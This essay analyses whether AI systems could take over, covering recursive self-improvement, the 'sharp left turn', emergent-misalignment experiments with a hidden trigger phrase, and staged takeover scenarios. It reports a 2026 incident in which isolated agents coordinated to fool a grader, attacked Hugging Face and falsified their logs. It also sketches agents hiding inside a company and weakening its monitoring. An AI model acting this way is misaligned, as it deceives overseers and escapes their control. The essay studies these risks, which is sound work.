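Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress would keep accelerating only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9 per cent. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they think the effect has been getting stronger.

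METR's result doesn't contradict this, because METR did not hold staff or computing power fixed. A gain below 15 per cent isn't very reassuring about missing capabilities either. If research doubled in speed and then stopped accelerating, a capability that would have taken four years to develop would still arrive in two.

Neither study establishes how far automation has gone across the industry. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

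### Which capabilities research could supply

Faster research wouldn't necessarily improve every ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that matter in the wider economy. AI's narrow capabilities might improve quickly while its broad ones barely improve.

How soon automated research improves a capability may depend on how quickly a system can find out whether it has succeeded. An attempt to break into a test computer works or fails within minutes, and a developer can repeat it a million times. A political strategy may take years to succeed, and nobody can rerun an election to see whether another plan would have worked better. Automated research will therefore probably improve hacking sooner than strategic planning. This is more reassuring about takeover than about misuse, because a person misusing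 the system can provide the strategy.

Developers do not have to train each ability separately. Language models learned a good deal about money, politics and war from ordinary text, and a better training method could improve many skills at once. An automated researcher that was only trying to make a model better at programming might also make it better at strategy.

### From new capabilities to loss of control

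People want many of the missing capabilities. Security companies want AI that finds software flaws, advertisers want AI that persuades, and almost any business could use AI that plans well. Nobody has to build these systems in secret, and an AI system that automates research could produce them by doing what its developers ask.

Other abilities might go unnoticed. Mint reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a human. This monitoring may catch an agent that breaks a rule, but it is less likely to reveal that an approved training run has produced a more manipulative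 model, because every step of that run could look normal. Developers would have to test the new model itself. A law that required tests only before public release would not cover models that a company used internally.

A dangerous ability that nobody has noticed leads to a takeover only if someone loses control of the system that has it. A research system that lacked strategic awareness could hardly plan to build a more capable system as an ally, since it would not understand how the ally's power could help it. The motive for a takeover would have to come from a person who misused the new system or from the new system itself.

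Drexler would expect research services trained for efficiency to have no aims beyond their tasks, but he warns that some combinations of reliable components could behave unexpectedly. A harmless research service could also build a system with a long planning horizon and a badly chosen goal. The service's lack of further aims would not make that system safe, so the motive premise needs separate support for each new system.

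The correction premise depends partly on speed. Suppose a company takes six weeks to test a model thoroughly and trains a new one every twelve. If research becomes four times as fast and testing does not, a new model arrives every three weeks and the company falls further behind with each one. AI could speed up testing too, but only if companies use it for that. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing to safety. Drexler argues that human checks need not slow basic research, because a new algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody applies it. People could let research run quickly and take their time deciding what to deploy. This works only if the systems doing the research cannot do serious harm before anyone deploys their results.

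## The sharp left turn and the first critical try

The correction premise is that people will not find and fix a dangerous fault in time. It needs an argument, because engineers usually correct faults by testing a machine, seeing how it fails and changing the design. There are two well-known arguments that this method may not work for AI. In the "sharp left turn", an AI's abilities spread to new fields and the safety training that worked before stops working. In the "first critical try", an AI able to defeat humanity fails for the first time, and nobody is left who could try again.

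These arguments are independent, though people often present them together. If a sharp left turn happened in a system that people could still switch off, they could study what went wrong and train a better one. A first critical try could also come after slow, steady progress.

### Why capabilities might spread further than alignment

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that some developer will eventually build an AI that works well far outside the conditions of its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own, probably without training for its most skilled feats. Its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers want, would not spread in the same way. The argument makes three claims:

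1. An AI's capabilities will come to work in many fields for which nobody trained it.
2. The methods that kept earlier systems aligned will fail during this change.
3. People will not step in successfully, either because they don't notice the change or because they can't find a better method in time.

Some versions add that abilities in every field will spread at once, or that the change will come in a single jump. The basic argument doesn't require either claim, though either would leave people less time if true.

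Soares imagines a developer whose AI behaves well in many video games. It follows instructions in plain English, lets certain characters remove it from a game and doesn't strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. The developer concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities extend beyond its training. It keeps what it learned about not fooling itself, but it starts avoiding shutdown and deceiving the developer when deception is useful.

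Soares expects this difference because training corrects bad reasoning in a way that it does not correct bad goals. An AI that reasons badly will make mistakes in almost any task, so training on many different tasks pushes it towards the same good methods. Those methods work for any goal, and nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers intended. As its reasoning improves, it may see that staying in operation would serve whatever goal it has, which gives it a reason to drop the habit of accepting shutdown. That last step relies on the motive premise, which requires a long enough planning horizon.

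The argument is hard to test in advance. Language models answer moral questions well, but Soares does not count this as much evidence against his view, because he expects AI to do well on such measures before the turn. He admits that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late. He might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he doesn't say which thresholds. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later defence, presents the idea as a claim about the mechanisms that could break alignment, not as an observation that capabilities have so far spread further than alignment. That makes the argument easier to defend against the evidence from today's well-behaved models, but it then depends on how convincing the mechanisms are.

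### The evolution analogy

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on genes, including through relatives. It produced drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough while humans had few other options. Humans later came to understand genetics and could have made genetic fitness their goal, but they kept enjoying food and sex for their own sake and invented condoms. They became capable enough to land on the moon, but their behaviour moved away from what selection had favoured.

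Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that natural selection is much like AI training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he suggests animal breeding as a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and obedience, humans would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour. The breeding might still fail at a level of ability far beyond that range.

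Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also rejects the usual analogy. Because humans learn most things within one lifetime, he compares AI training to that lifetime and the program developers write to the genome. He then imagines Ev, a designer who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago, tested them in the Africa of that time and left. When she returns, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video games instead of their surroundings, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She had a sensible reason for each drive but had not foreseen the world humans would build.

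Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think the human case went fairly well, because people still have children and have not gone extinct. He replies that whether Ev should be pleased depends on what she originally wanted, which the story leaves open. His comparison depends instead on her being surprised, as developers might be.

The human example shows that a learning system can outgrow the conditions in which its drives worked. But it is only one case, and nobody was supervising humans when it happened, whereas developers can test an AI, look inside it and retrain it.

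### The senses of generality behind the turn

In a follow-up, Soares describes the turn as a system sliding into the "AGI" capabilities well, meaning a set of reasoning methods that training tends to pull AI towards. He doesn't think the AI must redesign itself for this to happen. Automated AI research could cause a jump, but humans overtook other animals without being able to rebuild their own brains.

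Byrnes describes the ability involved more precisely. He says that open-ended progress needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones, and build further ideas on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper could do all three, and would come out knowing more mathematics. The game-playing program AlphaZero could also improve by itself, but only because it had a perfect simulator of the game to determine who had won. Software that checks formal proofs can provide similar feedback in mathematics. Law, business and military strategy have no such check, so people rely heavily on their own sense of whether an idea is coherent.

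A system with this ability would keep discovering options that its training never covered. It could still use experiments and consistency checks to find false beliefs in any field, but experiments could not reveal a bad goal in the same way.

The argument for a sharp left turn depends mainly on generality in the sense of an ability to learn. It also requires the system to combine knowledge from different fields, since threatening the whole world would mean using physics, biology and psychology in one plan. The system needs less breadth at the start, because if it can learn, it may acquire the other skills later. If we replace "general intelligence" with "great skill at hacking", the explanation for the turn largely disappears, because a program that became much better only at finding software flaws would gain no new understanding of its own shutdown.

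Byrnes judged in 2025 that publicly available models did not have this ability to any significant degree. They could notice that an idea made no sense, but noticing it did not permanently change what they knew. He expected a transition that might take a couple of years, and feared that people would waste that time. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 had a related weakness. They generated sensible hypotheses but were poor at deciding which ones to pursue.

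Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge argue that alignment may generalize further than capabilities. As Byrnes summarizes it, people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that learned human preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do.

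Byrnes thinks much depends on supervision. While people take part in nearly every step, they can say whether they like each new option. An AI working alone for a long time would have to rely on the motives it started with, and these might change as it reconsidered its own ideas. A commenter beneath the review says language models learn about human wishes from vast amounts of text, which gives them far more detailed guidance than Ev's few drives. This makes a crude misunderstanding less likely, but a model could understand a wish without being motivated to fulfil it.

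### One capability that makes a test uninformative

The narrower claim that **one capability crosses a level at which earlier safety tests stop being informative** can support some of the same conclusions. An AI good at hacking might escape the closed environment testers use to contain it. One good at persuasion might mislead the people who grade its answers. One with enough situational awareness might recognise a test and behave differently in it. None of these cases requires competence across most cognitive tasks.

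Suppose that a system has a dangerous fault with probability p, and that each test would reveal the fault, if it exists, with probability d. If the tests are independent, the probability that the fault exists after n clean results is

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

With p at 20 per cent, the results are as follows:

| Chance that a test reveals the fault | Probability of a fault after 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
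|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About 8 per cent | About 0.001 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | About 18 per cent | About 8 per cent |
| Zero | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |

The evaluator sees the same clean results in every row. A new model that can recognise the tests and hide the fault may belong in the bottom row even though its predecessor belonged in the top one. In that case, the evaluator would learn nothing from more tests of the same kind.

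The restated claim implies only that a clean record on old tests does not show that a new system is safe. It gives no reason to think that the fault exists, since the probability in the bottom row is still the 20 per cent we assumed at the start. It also does not rule out other safeguards. A system that recognises written tests may still have no access to money or other computers, and developers may be able to measure its ability to recognise tests before they trust its scores. For the correction premise to hold, the fault must also cause harm before anyone devises a better test.

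Even so, the change could be sudden. A system might already be good at several things and lack only the awareness of its own situation that would let it use them together. The danger could then rise sharply once the system gained that awareness, even if each ability had improved slowly. This argument again depends on abilities combining, but it doesn't require the open-ended learning that Byrnes describes.

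### What emergent misalignment adds

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" offer more direct evidence about how behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

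The model showed no such broad change when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. Plausibly, the first set of examples taught the model to act like an assistant with bad intentions, and it then behaved like one elsewhere.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

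These results support the narrower claim about tests. Developers who changed a model's behaviour in one field and then tested only that field could miss a serious change elsewhere. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote insecure code and misbehaved more broadly only when the request contained a certain phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model safe, even though it needed no plan to deceive them.

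These experiments are weaker evidence for the sharp left turn. The models did not become more capable, so a leap in ability cannot explain why their alignment failed. Their bad behaviour spread easily to new subjects, which suggests that a model's character can generalise. If good character spreads as easily, the results give Pope and Millidge some support. However, the experiments tested the spread of bad behaviour more directly than the spread of good behaviour, and they did not involve a system that keeps learning for months.

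### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. He and Soares returned to the point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the book's distinction between "Before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and "After", when it could succeed and so must never try.

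Developers have to test an AI's alignment Before, and it then has to hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to trying out a co-worker called Bob as the mock dictator of a town and then making him the dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

The first-critical-try argument requires an irreversible failure and a difference between test conditions and real ones. Neither depends on generality in any of its three senses. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky's 2026 restatement, defines a critical try as one that would probably rule out another. If astronomers see an asteroid early enough, people could launch a mission to deflect it, see the result and launch another if needed. A shield close to the Earth would be a critical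 try, because nobody would know whether it worked until the asteroid arrived.

Other examples in the discussion involve no intelligent opponent. Engineers could not correct the Viking lander after they lost their only channel for doing so. The Mars Observer probe failed after vapour had built up for 11 months, with no sensor to detect it.

People can succeed at a task that allows only one attempt. France could not try again after Germany got past the Maginot Line, France's chain of border defences, but Germany also had a single attempt, and it succeeded. The claim that alignment will fail on the first critical try therefore needs a further reason to think that real conditions will differ from the tests in ways that matter. Not every difference does, and one commenter on the book notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difference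 will matter for AI because a powerful system would, for the first time, see a realistic chance of taking over.

### An irreversible release by a specialised system

Suppose a biology program designs a genetic change that stops mosquitoes from carrying a disease and spreads through the wild population by itself. The program can't hold a conversation or make plans, and it has no goals beyond its calculation. Biologists test the mosquitoes in cages and find no problem, so a government releases them. In the wild, the change harms other insects that farmers need, and nobody can recapture the mosquitoes.

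This release meets both conditions because the cages differed from the wild and the mistake is permanent. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, a commenter gives a similar example, saying that large-scale genetic engineering could have this quality if it mixed into the general gene pool. The first critical try therefore passes the restatement test as a general point about irreversible mistakes.

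But people would survive the mosquito disaster and could design the next release more carefully. A takeover would kill or disempower the people who might learn from the failure. This difference comes from the success premise. The first critical try explains why a mistake with an AI able to defeat humanity would be final, but it is not evidence that a limited AI could defeat humanity.

### Whether smaller failures would teach enough

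Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn beforehand by building toy versions of alignment failures and studying deception in weak models. He also thinks training need not involve a drastic shift from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase.

Participants in the *Irretrievability* discussion disagree about whether this answers Yudkowsky. Some say he never claimed people could learn nothing, only that they would not learn enough. That leaves the question of how much they would learn, which neither the word "critical" nor the existence of earlier experiments can settle.

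An alignment researcher in the discussion of the book gives the gradual-progress reply in more detail. Developers will not promote Bob from mock mayor to dictator in one step. Many Bobs will first do the work of interns, then of senior staff, and later perhaps run a real town and a province. If they had bad motives, some of them would make visible mistakes along the way, because they would be unlikely to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

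Others in the discussion reply that only the last failure needs to go unnoticed. Developers might catch and correct every visible case of scheming, yet miss a system that has briefly considered a takeover and concluded that it can't win yet. Until a takeover was actually possible, they could not check whether their monitoring would catch such thoughts under those conditions. Christiano doubts that AI would hide its abilities while it waits, because training rewards impressive performance and so selects against systems that hold back. This is a good reason to expect hidden abilities to show, but a weaker reason to expect hidden motives to show, because an AI could perform every task brilliantly while waiting for a better opportunity.

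An AI may also have no plan to hide. The planner in the earlier calculation behaved well only while its chance of getting caught was too high, and nobody would have seen it struggling to conceal a plan. But small unauthorised gains become worthwhile long before a takeover does, so a planner with a dangerous goal would probably take some first. The hacking incidents of 2026 fell far short of a takeover and at least gave developers failures to study.

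The gradual-progress reply is stronger when we consider separate capabilities instead of general intelligence. The same alignment researcher points out that a takeover would involve several capabilities, such as hacking and making bioweapons, and that models will probably develop these at different stages. If a model becomes dangerous at hacking while still poor at strategy, people may see what it does with that skill and survive. A general system that acquired all the abilities together would give less warning. However, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* notes that a better way of generating training data could disrupt gradual improvement, and that a jump to superintelligence could follow years of predictable progress.

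Warnings also have to change what people do. Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder but affects the scientific problem less. A commenter on *Irretrievability* describes a similar failure before the Chernobyl accident. The commenter says at least two people had independently worked out how that type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The technical fix seemed too expensive, so the manuals told operators to avoid those conditions. However, the control system did not display the key number they needed to do so.

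## Whether a bundle of capabilities could be enough for a takeover

The argument about the first critical try depends on the premise that an AI could defeat humanity. One way to test this premise is to construct a takeover scenario from separate capabilities and see where it fails.

To take over, an AI would have to gain resources and access, keep people from stopping it, overcome those who fought back, and keep running without human labour.

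| Stage | Capabilities that would carry it | Breadth needed | Where it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain resources and access | Cyber offence or persuasion | Little, since one route may be enough | Well-defended systems |
| Keep people from stopping it | Planning, with cyber offence or deception | Some, since it has to deal with both software and people | A mistake that alerts people |
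| Overcome opposition | Planning, with weapons research, cyber offence or persuasion | A lot | Opponents who adapt |
| Run without human labour | Research, engineering and control of robots | A great deal | Repairs and unwritten knowledge |

The stages can overlap, and people might complete one of them for the AI, for example by putting it in charge of a company's servers.

### Superior intellect or superior numbers

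In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases. People build an AI that at first depends on them to improve it. It becomes better at AI design than they are, and improves itself until it has all six of the superpowers Bostrom describes. It then prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate while it gathers resources. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly. This account depends mainly on self-improvement, because an AI with every superpower would face few obstacles in the later phases.

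Karnofsky does without the superpowers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AI with roughly human abilities that wins because there are so many copies of it. Each copy can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He supposes that training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that trained it could then run a single copy for

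10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

Karnofsky based these figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, using values for a scenario in which such AI arrives early, around 2036. The figures are very uncertain, but the argument would hold even if they were far off. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be about 30 million copies.

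Karnofsky's argument depends on each copy having a broad range of abilities. He doesn't assume superior intellect, but he does assume the breadth of a remote worker, who can write software, negotiate a lease and design a machine. If each copy were a superb hacker and nothing else, three hundred million of them would find many more software flaws than one would, but they still couldn't design a machine.

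The argument also depends on coordination among AIs. Some people object that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so no single system could defeat everyone. Karnofsky replies that this balance would not help if the AIs sided with one another against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of each side. This reply is fair, but it assumes that AIs built by rivals for different purposes would cooperate. If many of them stayed loyal to their users and reported what they knew, humans would have a large population of AIs on their side too.

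Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* rules out a different set of assumptions, including advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman manipulation, and relies on speed, memory and better strategic planning. An AI would then need "the right mix of capabilities", much as an army can win through numbers, supplies or communications without being the best at everything. The essay adds that surroundings matter. A data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do very little, whereas an AI in a connected society can rent computers anonymously and pose as a human on a video call. Like Karnofsky, the essay removes some superhuman powers but still assumes broad ability, since its scenarios involve a system that can do any cognitive task a human can, 100 times as fast.

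### Gaining access through computers

Cyber offence is one of the easiest capabilities to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

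A newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also completed AISI's other simulation, which involves industrial equipment and which the earlier version had failed to complete. Ten attempts is a small sample, but other results also suggest rapid progress. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

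These simulations are easier than real attacks on well-defended networks. AISI points out that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. It concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had such access. The simulations will also be less informative about future models, because a test that a model can already pass is a poor measure of further progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had not shown up on benchmarks where scores were near the maximum.

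Hacking might be enough to begin a takeover even if people ran very few AIs. In Karnofsky's scenario, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies and earns money to rent more computing power. From the outside, this could look like a small financial firm renting servers. Hacking lets the AI make its first copies, but the rest of the plan requires persuasion and business skill.

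### Gaining access through people

There is now good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research, and they could win cash bonuses.

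The experimenters then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage disappeared only when it had to write messages about as short as theirs, and about as slowly. Normally it produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly by making more factual claims, whether or not they were accurate. That explanation helps the case for a narrow bundle, because the AI didn't seem to need special insight into human psychology. It also suggests that the advantage could shrink in settings where nobody can deliver 300 words at once, such as a spoken conversation.

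In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence. So the AI could influence what people did as well as what they said.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI that needed someone to guard a secret server for a year would have to keep persuading them, and the task would be much riskier than giving away part of £1. The participants had also chosen to take part in a paid study, whereas an AI seeking accomplices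 would have to reach people who might ignore it or become suspicious.

An AI that rarely persuades people to help it could approach more of them, but this would increase the risk of exposure. If it contacted a million people, and one in 100,000 agreed to help while one in 1,000 reported it, it would gain 10 helpers but be reported 1,000 times. It would probably do better to hire people who think they are working for an ordinary company. That takes less persuasion but more money, and it works only for jobs that look innocent.

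### Keeping people from stopping it

Once an AI has access, its prospects depend on what happens when it fails. If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and failure costs nothing, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At April's 30 per cent success rate, ten attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If the first failure led defenders to shut the AI down, the chance would stay at 30 per cent. A long campaign would be even less likely to succeed. If an AI needed ten such attacks in a row to work and any failure was final, it would succeed only 0.6 per cent of the time, even at the newer version's 60 per cent rate. The simulation had no penalty for alarms, so its results are most informative about an attacker that can fail and try again.

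Karnofsky thinks AIs attempting a takeover would want a "headquarters", a place to run servers that people could not easily switch off. Human allies might rent the property in their own names. Or AIs might exploit flaws in a company's security and use its servers for their own purposes while appearing to do its work. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory openly. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions also give them and can still move very quickly from quiet to open fighting.

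An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about whether AIs would cooperate in this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

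The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automatic scorer graded their tests so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Nobody had designed them to work as a group, but they divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own results, because the information would help the others. Together they did things that none could have done alone. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications.

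This makes Karnofsky's assumption of coordination more believable, but the agents were in an unusually good position to cooperate. They were all trying to pass the same kind of test, and one company ran them all. AIs with different goals, working for rival companies, would have less reason to help one another. About 500 of the agents that used the message board did not join the attack, though some may have run out of time. The LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes one agent that called the plan malicious and refused to take part. A conspiracy among millions of AIs could fail if even a few warned people.

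The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were pursuing test scores and did not try to gain lasting control of anything. Many put great effort into defeating a check on their records that OpenAI had apparently never built, so they misunderstood their situation. Activity declined after many of their runs ended. The evidence is also incomplete, because Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read most of the records, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report.

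Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating on tests that people knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In one possible route she describes for the rest, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models. The company gives them more and more of its work. By the time the agents control the company, governments and armies may depend on its systems.

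A commenter asked how the agents would seize power, and doubted that most methods, such as a robot coup, would be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra had predicted only that the hidden operation would happen within that time. Her "50%" reflects how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were, and doesn't mean that they had half the physical power they would need. But a fairly narrow bundle of capabilities might still go far by her route. Inside a software company, an AI could do a lot with cyber offence, deception and planning, while people supplied the money, chips and electricity.

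### Overcoming opposition

Eventually some people would probably notice and fight back. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might build overwhelming military equipment, take control of other people's equipment by hacking, or develop weapons such as engineered pathogens.

Each of these might work for a while, but opponents would adapt. After a cyberattack, an army could disconnect its equipment, replace the affected parts or go back to radios and paper maps. A pathogen could kill enormous numbers of people, including those who ran the power stations the AI needed. An AI would have to predict such consequences and prepare for them, which takes strategic planning across several fields. The strongest results on single capabilities are little evidence of that ability, because AISI's simulated network had no defenders and nobody in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations was arguing the other side.

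An AI might find it easier to deter humans than to defeat them. Karnofsky points out that people could hesitate to attack an AI headquarters that had become dangerous enough, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. A single terrible weapon might be enough to protect the AI from attack. But protecting a base falls far short of controlling humanity, and the AI would still have to keep the base supplied.

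TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a takeover scenario in which an AI uses communication, social engineering and long-range planning to manipulate events. According to the site, such scenarios become possible once AIs have the dangerous capabilities it lists. This treats the list as sufficient, even though people might use equally persuasive AI to argue back. The sources cited for the scenario don't show that these capabilities would be enough. They include a report of Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, which is evidence of a politician's opinion, not of what persuasion can achieve. An AI that ruled by persuasion would still need people to do the physical work.

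### Running without human labour

If an AI killed everyone while it still relied on people for electricity, it would soon shut down. Existing chips might last for years, but a power grid needs constant attention. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed tracking progress towards "self-sufficient" AI. She means a population of AIs that, together with the factories, power plants and robots that support it, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

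To survive without people, AIs would need a very wide range of abilities. They would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make chips from them. They would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out, and cope with any pollution they caused. Ability alone wouldn't be enough, because people might still be running the power plants when the crisis came, and the AIs might not have enough robots to replace them. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years.

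Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra trace their disagreement partly to robots. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee replies that human hands are still far better at handling objects, and that a robot that breaks down every week is uneconomical however clever it is. Six years earlier, he expected a simple delivery robot to spread everywhere soon, but it still hasn't.

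They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know small things about particular machines. Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of this knowledge, since automating chip production would be very profitable. She also thinks that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her second answer assumes an AI that is general in the sense that it can learn, so it doesn't apply to an AI with a fixed set of skills.

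Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest. He thinks an AI civilisation would still need far more than a few thousand human workers, because a modern economy has so many tasks that need someone on site, in so many places. For example, if robots do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the remaining 1 per cent.

Cotra would like someone to measure how many people the AI population depends on. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could meet its needs by coercing or bribing a small group. These people might not need much skill, because the AI could give them step-by-step instructions through earpieces. Lee agrees that AI could direct a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything, if people were willing to obey.

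An AI would have to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but not for every kind of takeover. It could keep people alive and rule them, as human dictators do. The less it relied on robots, the more it would need persuasion, surveillance or force to stop workers from striking or sabotaging the power supply.

### Where combination becomes hard to avoid

A narrow bundle of capabilities could plausibly carry an AI through the early part of a takeover, without it knowing how to run a mine or win a war. Strong hacking might get it money and computing power, and with enough skill at planning and deception it might stay hidden inside a company that gave it both.

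Defeating opponents and replacing human labour seem to require combining different capabilities. An AI that disabled an army's computers would also have to know what the army would do next, whether the AI's own power supply would last, and who would repair the lines if it failed. A specialist in each of these fields would not be enough unless something combined their answers into one plan.

The AI might not need to have every skill itself. Suppose separate automated systems already ran a country's mines, power stations and factories. An AI that could hack into them would gain their capabilities, and 300 million copies of it might be able to supervise them all. But it would still have to keep the systems working together when one of them lost a part that no automated system could replace, and the people who normally fixed such failures would now be its opponents.

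## The claim that takeover is impossible without general intelligence

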